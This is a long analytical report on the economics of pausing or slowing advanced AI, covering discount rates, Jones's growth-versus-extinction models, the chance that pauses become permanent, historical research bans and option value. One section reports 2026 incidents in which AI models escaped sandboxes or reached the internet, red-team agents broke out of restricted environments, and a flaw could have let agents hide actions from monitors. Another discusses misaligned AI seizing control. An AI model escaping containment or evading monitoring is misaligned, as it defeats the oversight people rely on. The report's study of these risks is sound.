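Discounting matters most when safety research is slow, because a small change in the threshold then adds decades of waiting. Discounting has little effect when the risk halves every year.

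Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.76%, and this makes impatience look less important than it is. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year and life after launch is twice as good. At the actual death rate, people with no pure time preference (δ = 0) should wait until the risk is down to 6.4%, but those with a δ of 3% should launch at 15.6%. For the second group, most of the reason to hurry is impatience for a better life rather than the danger of dying first.

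This is even clearer when very few people die before the launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the starting risk is 50%, and safety research is fast at first and then slows down. The best pause is 1.3 years at the ordinary death rate he assumes. If everyone's death rate had already fallen to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate and 14.9 years at 1.5%.

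The argument for hurrying also depends on how soon life improves. In the calculation of D*, with a 3% discount rate and the value of a year doubling at launch, a one-percentage-point cut in risk was worth ten months of delay. If the improvement arrived ten years after launch, the same cut would be worth twelve months.

### Is a life of 1,400 years worth 35 lives of 40?

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom infers from this that additional years are worth less to people who already expect many. He models this with a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical in health economics studies. A life twice as long is then 1.67 times as good, so people would want at least a 60% chance of winning to take the bet. A life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good.

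Diminishing returns make people more cautious, though less than one might expect. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they lengthen the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and launching then still carries a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. These figures assume a curvature of 0.26, which is mild. Someone who thought a 200-year life was nearly as good as a 1,400-year life would need a higher curvature and would wait longer.

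### Growth against extinction

Returns to wealth probably diminish much faster than returns to years of life. Jones (2023; journal version 2024) shows how much this matters in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, with some chance each year of ending humanity. People decide how long to run it, and their consumption then stays at the level it has reached.

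Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's consumption of $40,000. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, running the AI for another year gives up 1% of all future life, which is worth 6% of consumption, and gains 10% of consumption, so the AI is worth starting. At a risk of 2%, the loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so people should never turn the AI on. Pure time preference makes no difference here because the gain and the loss both last forever.

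Staying alive matters more as people get richer, so at a 1% risk they should stop developing AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption instead of six. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes.

| Curvature γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
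| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, extra wealth remains valuable enough that Jones's rule permits a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life has a maximum, however rich people are. Jones sets the value of a year today at 6 and gets a maximum of 7 when γ is 2, so even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better.

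The same calculation applies to the income people lose during a slowdown. In an earlier example, a two-year delay left people 15 times as rich as today after thirty years, instead of 17 times. Their lives that year are 1.7% worse than without the delay if γ is 1, and 0.1% worse if γ is 2. Anyone who thinks returns to wealth diminish as quickly as they do when γ is 2 should give little weight to lost income in rich countries and much more to lost years of life.

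Poor people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, an American with half the average consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average should accept no more than 0.8%. Jones concludes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, a conclusion that assumes the growth reaches them.

Jones says that his yearly risks are "completely made up", so the table illustrates how the trade-off works and is not a guide to what anyone should do. The result is also very sensitive to the risk chosen. Doubling it from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none.

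Houlden questions another assumption, that the economy stops growing as soon as the AI is off, and adds ordinary growth of 2%. With γ just above 1 and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, people should no longer run it at all, because they can get richer without taking that risk.

The rate of pure time preference, δ, also matters once ordinary growth is possible. With γ at exactly 1, it is best to run the AI for 15 years if δ is 4%, ten years if it is 2%, and not at all if it is 1%. More patient people are more willing to wait for ordinary growth to make them rich.

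Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that would bring 30% growth. The pause is worthwhile only if returns to wealth diminish slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. It raises the value of the future by about 3% in the best case and lowers it by about 0.4% in the worst. He also calculated the best length for a pause, but later reported a mistake in the code. In the corrected results, some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original results had shown none to be.

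### Longer lives raise the tolerable risk again

In Jones's second model, AI can reduce deaths as well as raise growth. The choice is now between never using AI and using it forever, which carries a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

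| Curvature γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10%, deaths halved | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth barely raises the tolerable risk, but halving the death rate raises it to more than 25%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra wealth makes each year slightly better, whereas an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost to a catastrophe.

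A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. At the 1% discount rate Jones uses, an expected life of 100 years counts as 50, and one of 200 years counts as about 67. The shorter life is worth three-quarters as much as the longer one, so people who care only about the length of their lives should accept a risk of up to 25% to get the longer one.

This supports the suggestion from Bostrom's models that a serious case for speed depends on AI extending people's lives. If AI would only make rich countries richer, even a 5% risk is too high for anyone with a γ of 2. But Jones's second model, like Bostrom's launch-or-never model, exaggerates what people lose by waiting.

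We can use the model to judge a slowdown instead. With γ at 2 and a launch risk of 4%, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points when AI only speeds up growth, or by 1.2 points when it also halves the death rate. At a launch risk of 10%, AI that only sped up growth wouldn't be worth launching, so delaying it would lose nothing.

Jones also considers people who hardly discount the future. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen life, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. If it also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises from 30% to 91%, which seems strange for someone who cares deeply about future generations.

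Much of this comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that fewer deaths mean faster population growth forever. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long. The tolerable risk is then 50%, which is still very high because the only alternative is for every future generation to live half as long. A two-year slowdown would still give nearly all of those generations their longer lives, so without discounting, almost any reduction in risk would justify it.

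### Spending money to reduce the risk

A slowdown is only one way to reduce the danger from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares that danger with the COVID pandemic, during which Americans gave up about 4% of national income in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income.

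How much to spend depends on how well the money works. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure, with a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption. This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of income.

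Jones's full model gives larger numbers. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of what spending can eliminate. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the best amount averages more than 8%, though it is zero when the risk is low and spending does little. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now", and reports that 1% of American national income would be more than $310 billion a year.

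All these figures count only people now alive, discount later years by 1% and set γ at 2, so they don't rely on the distant future. Given these figures, anyone who values lives as governments do would find it hard to dismiss a 1% risk. But nobody knows how much spending can improve safety. If researchers need to study more capable systems or run experiments that take time, extra money may not replace a delay.

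If spending can lower the risk without postponing medical progress, it avoids the objection that a slowdown would cause deaths. A developer who opposes a slowdown for that reason needs a different argument for rejecting the spending as well.

### Is impatience a good reason?

Ramsey rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds in 1928. Ord says that two other economists, Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod, also rejected it, and that moral philosophers generally agree with them. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space, and nobody thinks a death counts for less because it happens farther away.

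People often choose a smaller benefit now over a larger one later, but Ord argues that it is hard to tell whether they really prefer this or are giving in to temptation against their own judgement. He also cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent about timing when the benefit goes to someone else, such as their children or future generations. A government that cites people's impatience to justify discounting future lives is therefore applying to others a preference that people have, at most, about their own lives.

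The economist Tjalling Koopmans defended discounting on the grounds that without it, the value of an endless future is infinite, and we can't compare one infinite sum with another. This is a real reason to want a discount rate, but it doesn't show that later lives matter less. Ord avoids the problem by considering futures that are very long but finite. He adds that discounting doesn't always solve it, since the total is still infinite if value grows faster than the discount rate.

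Kenneth Arrow objected that a zero rate demands too much of people living now, who would have to save most of their income for their descendants. A slowdown raises a more serious version of the same worry. In the table for D*, with life twice as good after launch and a δ of 0.1%, removing one percentage point of risk was worth 25 years of delay. At the present death rate, more than 1.5 billion people would die over that time. If AI could have saved most of them, that delay seems too much to ask of people living now.

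But discounting is a crude answer to this objection. If we are asking too much of people alive today, we can limit the sacrifice directly or give their claims extra weight. A discount rate also gives less weight to the claims of a child born in twenty years than to those of a child born in ten, though neither is alive now to make a sacrifice.

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that impatience is a weak reason to speed up progress in general. If faster progress also makes humanity end sooner, favouring it out of impatience would be "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

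In the earlier example of a civilisation with five years left, a one-year delay that also postponed the end raised the total value from 15 to 16. Someone who discounted each year by more than about 8.4% would still refuse the delay.

Ord's point has less force against people who want AI sooner because they or their parents may die waiting, since they would have a reason to hurry even if δ were zero. An old man may also care more about next year than the year after, and it would be odd to call that a mistake when the life is his own. His impatience gives other people some reason to hurry for his sake, but it doesn't reduce a risk to his granddaughter's life.

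## Could a delay, or a launch, become impossible to undo?

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that every delay ends when planned. If a delay never ended, people would permanently lose the benefits of advanced AI, even though nobody had intended that. A launch could also make a bad outcome permanent without killing anyone. Both would be cases of lock-in, but the risk of the first is a reason to hurry and the risk of the second is a reason to wait.

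### How a temporary pause could become permanent

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". This could happen if a government kept extending a temporary ban, even if it never voted for a permanent one.

One possible cause is hyperbolic discounting, which means caring far more about right now than about slightly later. Bostrom gives the example of someone who has resolved to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. An ordinary discount rate could explain her hesitation only if she discounted the future by about 50% a minute. She would be happy to get in five minutes from now, but in five minutes she will want to wait again.

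Suppose a launch brings danger and upheaval that count as a loss of 10 in the year it happens, followed by benefits worth 18, and each year of waiting reduces the benefits by 1. Officials who weigh all years equally get 8 by launching now and 7 by launching next year, so they launch now. If they instead count everything after the current year at half its value, launching now is worth −1 and launching next year is worth 3.5, so they plan to launch next year. When next year comes, they put it off again for the same reason.

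Bostrom points out that something similar could happen even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by then other young and healthy people will be in charge. In his timing model, this lengthens the wait but does not make it endless. An endless delay would need another cause, such as new fears that replace the old ones.

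He expects that competition between developers would usually prevent endless procrastination. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over the date.

Stigma could also keep a ban in place. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for technical reasons than if it results from a mass movement against the idea of superintelligence. A politician who wanted to end a ban created by such a movement would have to defend building something that voters had learned to regard as monstrous.

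A body set up to enforce a ban might also outlast its purpose. Its inspectors' jobs would depend on the danger, and the public would blame them for allowing a disaster but rarely for delaying a cure. Bostrom adds that a strong control apparatus could push the world toward totalitarianism. People might then be unable to end the ban even if most wanted to.

Development might not resume even after a ban ended, which is the worry behind wolajacy's prediction that a pause would turn into an AI winter. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it recovered both times, which counts against a winter being permanent. But the field needed far less money to recover then than it would now.

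### Would a world without advanced AI be a catastrophe?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four kinds. Humanity might die out. It might stagnate permanently, surviving but never reaching technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. It might reach maturity in a form that is terrible and can't be fixed. Or it might reach a good form of maturity and later ruin it.

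He includes stagnation because his definition is based on lost potential, not deaths. On the figures used earlier, a million years of life on Earth would contain 10¹⁴ lives, while a billion years in a settled supercluster would contain 10³⁰. If humanity got the first future when it could have had the second, only one in ten quadrillion of the possible lives would be lived. By this measure, stagnation is almost exactly as bad as extinction, even if everyone on Earth is happy.

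Many people will find that hard to accept. Nearly every ethical view treats extinction as terrible, but someone who sees no duty to fill the galaxy with people might be content with a peaceful Earth that never built superintelligence. The claim is also open to empirical doubt, because a ban on advanced AI would not stop the rest of science, and humanity might still reach technological maturity, only more slowly.

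How long a ban must last to count as permanent also depends on whose lives matter. On the impersonal view, a thousand-year ban would be a short postponement if humanity's future lasted a billion years, because it would use up only a millionth of that time. But almost everyone alive today would die before an eighty-year ban ended, so for them the loss would be permanent.

### How much risk of a permanent delay is worth taking?

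Let q be the probability that a delay never ends. Let p₀ be the catastrophe risk without the delay and p₁ the risk after it. If we count a successful launch as 1 and a catastrophe as 0, and let u be the value of a world that never has advanced AI, launching now is worth 1 − p₀ on average. Delaying is worth

(1 − q)(1 − p₁) + q × u

so the delay is worthwhile when

q < (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁ − u)

This leaves out the ordinary losses during a delay that ends, which are tiny on the impersonal view if the future is long. Suppose the delay cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. If never having advanced AI would lose everything of value, u is zero and q must be below 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If a world without it is half as good as success, q must be below 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The table gives the limit for other cases.

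| Fall in catastrophe risk | Never having AI is worth nothing | Worth half as much as success | Worth 70% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 19% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| 20% to 15% | 5.9% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| 20% to 10% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 20% to 2% | 18.4% | 37.5% | 64.3% |

If a world without advanced AI is at least 80% as good as success, even a permanent ban would be no worse than launching now at a 20% risk, so there is no limit on q.

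Short slowdowns reduce the risk less, so they are worthwhile only if the chance of their becoming permanent is smaller. In an earlier example, a two-year slowdown cut the risk from 10% to 8.1%. If u is zero, that slowdown is worthwhile only if the chance that it never ends is below 2.1%. When the slowdown was certain to end, a reduction of two in a billion was enough to justify two years of waiting on the impersonal view. Anyone who takes that view should therefore worry much less about how long a planned slowdown lasts than about whether it will end.

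On the person-affecting view, u depends on how much longer and better AI would make people's lives. With Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, u is about 3% and the limit on q, for a fall in risk from 20% to 10%, is 11.5%. If a successful launch would give people only 60 years, u is 67% and the limit is 43%. With the longer life expectancy and a 3% discount rate, the limit is 29%. (All three limits would be lower if we also counted the deaths during an ordinary delay.)

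A pause can do almost as much harm as a permanent one if it merely lasts a very long time. Suppose it has a constant chance e of ending each year, so that it lasts 1/e years on average, while other dangers carry an extinction hazard of h. The chance that humanity dies out before the pause ends is

h / (e + h)

which takes the place of q. With h at 0.1% a year and u at zero, this stays below 11% as long as the pause lasts less than 125 years on average. For people alive today, ordinary death is the danger that might come first. At the present death rate of 0.76% a year, and with 1,400-year lives to gain, they should accept the same reduction in risk only if the pause would last less than about 19 years on average. The limit is shorter still if we allow for the fact that they are ageing.

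### What happened to earlier pauses?

Biologists have paused a promising technology and then restarted it. On 26 July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, until an international conference assessed the hazards. Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued the guidelines in July 1976.

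The decision to resume took seven months and the detailed rules took two years. The pause was easier to end because its end depended on a conference, which somebody could organise, and because the people who had stopped wanted to start again. The guidelines also let experiments resume under different conditions, ranging from standard laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out for the most dangerous work. For certain experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

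NIH could amend the guidelines as scientists gained experience, and within a few years it was clear that the dangers were minimal. An AI pause might be harder to end in this way. Biologists could begin with harmless experiments and work up, but good behaviour in a weak AI system is limited evidence of how a much stronger one would behave.

Gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more harmful or contagious to study them, has a less encouraging history. On 17 October 2014, the American government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The journalist Talha Burki reports that the pause was to last until a review led to a new policy. This took 38 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when a new framework required a special review before the government funded the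 riskiest projects. Even then, officials had not decided what to do about a handful of the studies they had halted in 2014, according to *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump stopped the funding again until "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" was ready, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Officials had 120 days to write the policy and missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) reported that September. They released it on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The policy bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, as described in NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

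Both pauses were meant to end on nearly the same condition, a new policy, but most of the research could resume after the first, and the second became a ban. The politics had changed in between. Trump implied that this kind of research might have caused the COVID pandemic, and Reason observes that arguments about the virus's origins had polarised the debate. This fits Bostrom's view that a ban is harder to end when a political movement supports it, although people who think the research did cause the pandemic would say the government had simply learned how dangerous the research was. A later president could reverse the policy, and it does not stop work that other countries or private donors pay for.

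The American ban on supersonic flight over land had no condition for ending. The Federal Aviation Administration imposed it on civil aircraft in 1973 because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The rule limited speed, not noise, so a manufacturer could not satisfy it by building a quieter aircraft. It had lasted 52 years when Trump ordered the agency to repeal it in June 2025. The ban probably wasn't the only reason supersonic travel disappeared, since Concorde was expensive to run even over the ocean. But if a ban on AI lasted as long, many of the people now waiting for medicines developed with AI would die before it ended.

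American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about thirty years after 1978, even though there was no national ban. Costs had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and regulators tightened the rules after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Two new reactors in Georgia finally began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double the original cost estimate. This supports wolajacy's fear that an industry loses its ability to build when it stops building.

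Some states did pass bans. In 1976, California prohibited new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. The condition sounds reasonable, but nearly fifty years later nobody had met it. A law that allowed advanced AI only once developers had proved it safe could likewise block it for decades. Bostrom thinks safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but doubts lawmakers could write sensible criteria precisely enough.

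We cannot estimate q from these cases. People remember them because they were controversial, while pauses that ended quietly after a few months are mostly forgotten. Nobody knows how long the bans still in force will last. Some bans should be permanent, so their survival is not a failure. AI also promises more money and military power than any of these technologies did, which would make a ban on it harder to maintain. It frightens more people too, which might make a ban harder to lift.

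There are also too few past pauses. Under a rough rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has not happened in n cases has a chance of about 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next one. If we generously count the recombinant DNA pause, both gain-of-function pauses, the supersonic ban and the gap in reactor orders as five pauses that ended, the rule gives a q of 14%, above the 11% limit. To get below the 2.1% limit for the two-year slowdown, we would need 47 comparable pauses, all of which had ended.

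### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have stopped training several times. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the pause in training its latest models for release lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

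In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws in open-source software and in the company's own services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and cut off internet access before restarting. It also says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

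One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool used by popular web software. It could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems, so the pause had some benefit beyond OpenAI. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

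The company announced on 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier. It had chosen when to pause, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough. When Anthropic postponed a large training run, it likewise chose the length of the delay, six weeks. These pauses show that a company can stop and start again quickly, but they are very weak evidence about whether a government or a treaty organisation would. A developer that loses money every day it isn't training has a strong reason to resume, so the danger is that it resumes too early.

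### How a launch could fix a bad outcome

A bad launch could also be irreversible even if everyone survives. People might lose control to AI systems that pursue their own goals and leave humans alive but powerless. A small group might use obedient AI to seize power. Or a society might build its present values into the systems that run it, so that later generations cannot correct its mistakes. Bostrom (2013) classifies these outcomes as flawed forms of technological maturity.

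Past dictatorships have ended because dictators died, their heirs wanted different things, soldiers refused to shoot, or foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI with human-level abilities could remove most of these causes of change. A regime could store many digital copies of a detailed description of its goals, with error correction, so that the goals would not drift. AI systems designed to pursue those goals could interpret them in new situations, and the regime could check new systems against stored copies of the original systems. Its police, soldiers and officials could also be AI, so it would not depend on human loyalty.

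If such an institution had no rival strong enough to overthrow it, they think it could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. It requires AI that reliably does what its makers intend, and either an institution powerful enough to dominate the world or an agreement that nobody can break.

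Holden Karnofsky relied on this idea in a series of essays about why this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admits that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Later work by Finnveden and his colleagues supplies much of the missing analysis. But nobody can test a prediction about the next million years, and if any step in their argument is wrong, the regime could fall much sooner.

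This kind of lock-in is easy to miss if we measure a catastrophe by deaths. Bostrom notes that people might well survive the launch of a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours. If all that matters is how long people live, the highest tolerable chance of misalignment in his launch-or-never model could therefore be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. But a life of 1,400 years under a cruel regime may be worth less than an ordinary life of 40 years, and if it is worse than no life at all, living longer adds to the harm.

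The catastrophe risk p should thus include permanent tyranny as well as extinction, and a delay may not reduce both. Suppose the 20% risk consists of a 10% chance that AI escapes control and a 10% chance that somebody uses it to take over the world. Alignment research during the delay might halve the first risk and leave the second unchanged, so p would fall only to 15%. If never having AI is worth nothing, the delay would be worthwhile only if q is below 5.9% (see the table above). Alignment research could even increase the risk of tyranny, because a dictator needs AI that obeys. Reducing that risk takes other measures, such as laws about who may command the systems.

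### Is a ban easier to reverse than a bad launch?

Supporters of a slowdown can rightly reply that a government can lift a ban, while nobody can bring back an extinct species. This matters because a pause keeps the choice open, and this option value is larger if people will know more when they choose again. But the option has value only if they will be able to use it. The possibility of lifting the ban shows only that q is below 100%, whereas the delay in the main example requires q to be below 11% or 25%.

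A better argument for caution is that a bad regime established by advanced AI is likely to last much longer than one established to prevent such AI, if Finnveden and his colleagues are right that AI would remove the ordinary causes of change. A ban on advanced AI would leave those causes in place. The body enforcing it would have to rely on human inspectors, soldiers and politicians, who retire, quarrel and change their minds, and its member states could leave.

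This argument fails if the enforcers keep the technology for themselves. AI can already help a government watch its citizens, and a global ban might give one organisation both the best systems and the legal right to inspect everybody else. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Such a pause could bring about the tyranny that people hoped to avoid by delaying the launch. A ban is much easier to reverse if it also binds the people who enforce it.

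Bostrom considers three kinds of pause. In the first, the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This pause needs no new agency and ends on its own when a competitor catches up, but he thinks leads are now only a few months long. In the second, a single government imposes a moratorium, which can last longer and is more likely to outlive its usefulness. The third is an international prohibition. Tight enforcement would stop development everywhere, so no foreign competitor would pressure governments to end the ban. Loose enforcement would let development continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

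He sees a possible compromise in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle. With an expiry date, the pause ends if politicians do nothing. Suppose a pause lapses every two years unless both governments renew it, and each renewal has a 70% chance. The chance that the pause continues beyond ten years, which takes five renewals, is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If renewal becomes routine and the chance each time is 95%, this rises to 77%. An expiry date is therefore much better at preventing a pause from continuing through neglect than at preventing governments from repeatedly extending it.

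The pauses that are most likely to end may also reduce the risk least. Suppose a leading developer's short pause is certain to end and cuts the risk from 20% to 19%, while a global ban cuts it to 10% but has a 15% chance of never ending. If success is worth 1, and failure and a world that never has advanced AI are both worth 0, then launching at once is worth 0.80 on average, the short pause 0.81, and the ban 0.765. If a world that never has advanced AI is instead worth 0.5, the ban is worth 0.84 and is the best of the three.

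## What does waiting buy, and what can be missed meanwhile?

This report has so far mostly treated the risk of catastrophe as a known number, but nobody knows how dangerous a new AI system is. One reason to delay a launch is to find out. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out what that kind of delay is worth.

### How much is it worth to find out first?

Suppose a government must decide whether to clear a forest for farming before anyone knows how valuable the forest will prove to be. If it keeps the forest, it can still clear it later, but if it clears the forest, it can't bring it back. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in another paper that year, argued that comparing average values in such cases favours the irreversible choice too much. The comparison leaves out the option value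 of waiting, which is the benefit of deciding later with better information.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument. A government that commits now picks the option with the highest average value. A government that waits can pick the best option for whichever situation it turns out to face. So

option value = average of the best values − best of the average values

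The value of what we learn by waiting can't be negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice she would have made anyway. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, but it is zero if waiting brings no information.

To apply this to AI, suppose a successful launch is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and never launching 80. The catastrophe risk is either 30% or 2%, each equally likely, and a year of testing would reveal which.

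| | If the risk is 30% | If the risk is 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 70 | 98 | 84 |
| Never launch | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Test for a year, then choose | 80 (don't launch) | 98 (launch) | 89 |

The option value is 89 − 84, or 5. If a year's delay subtracts 1, waiting is worth 88 and is still the best choice.

The test has to be right more than 71% of the time for its benefit to outweigh the loss from delay. Bostrom's model also includes weak tests, in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Waiting for one of these would be worth 84.3, hardly better than launching at once.

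Information also has no value unless it could change the decision. If never launching were worth 10 instead of 80, the developer would launch even at a 30% risk, so the test would not change the decision and the year would be wasted. In this example, a perfect test is worth a year's delay only if never launching is worth between 72 and 96.

Many people in this debate fall outside that range. With Bostrom's life expectancies, never launching is worth about 3 on the same scale, so a test could stop the launch only by revealing a risk above 97%. Much the same is true for someone who thinks permanent stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction. For these people, waiting has to reduce the danger as well as reveal it to be worthwhile. If a year's work cut the 30% risk to 10%, waiting would be worth 93 even if never launching were worth only 10.

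In practice, option value may also matter less than how people value the outcomes themselves. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. The study found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much weight to give the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

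### When waiting is irreversible too

In the forest example, only one of the two choices is irreversible. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy usually involves irreversible losses on both sides. Suppose factories emit a pollutant that stays in the air for decades. If it proves worse than expected, a later ban can't remove what is already there, which is a reason to restrict it early. But if the government makes the factories buy expensive filters and the pollutant proves harmless, nobody gets the money back, which is a reason to delay the restriction.

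Advanced AI also involves both kinds of loss. Nobody may be able to undo the launch of a dangerous system, but if the system proves safe, the people who died during the year of testing are still lost permanently. In the example, the delay causes a loss of 1 whatever the test result, and testing would stop being worthwhile if that loss exceeded 5. So the irreversibility of a launch isn't enough on its own to justify waiting.

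Pindyck, drawing on work by Charles Kolstad and others, adds that irreversibility affects a decision now only if it might later prevent people from doing what they want. For instance, we can reduce greenhouse gas emissions to zero but can hardly make them negative, which matters if we might one day want to. With AI, we might want to switch off a system and be unable to, or want to launch one after the chance has passed.

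Suppose there is a probability c that launching becomes impossible during the year of testing. The world would then have to do without advanced AI, which is worth 80, and would have lost 1 to the delay. Waiting is worth

(1 − c) × 88 + c × 79

which beats the 84 from launching now as long as c is below 4/9, or about 44%. As with a delay that might never end, the limit is this high only because a world without advanced AI is almost as good as a launch in this example.

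### Should society adopt AI slowly while it learns?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use similar reasoning to ask how fast AI should spread through the economy. In their model, every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage continues.

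Society learns only by waiting, and each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. In the main example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40.

The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the technology first, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace as a disaster comes to seem less likely. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, a disaster would leave half of the sectors using it unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what each sector produces with it, then full adoption should take about 40 years. By the paper's formula, no sector should adopt it for about the first 18 years.

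In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it can be best to adopt a better technology more slowly. If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, the first sectors should start adopting it after about nine years, and full adoption should take almost 60. One reason is that they assume a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that they discount future output by 4% a year. When output grows almost that fast, distant years count nearly as much as early ones, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total.

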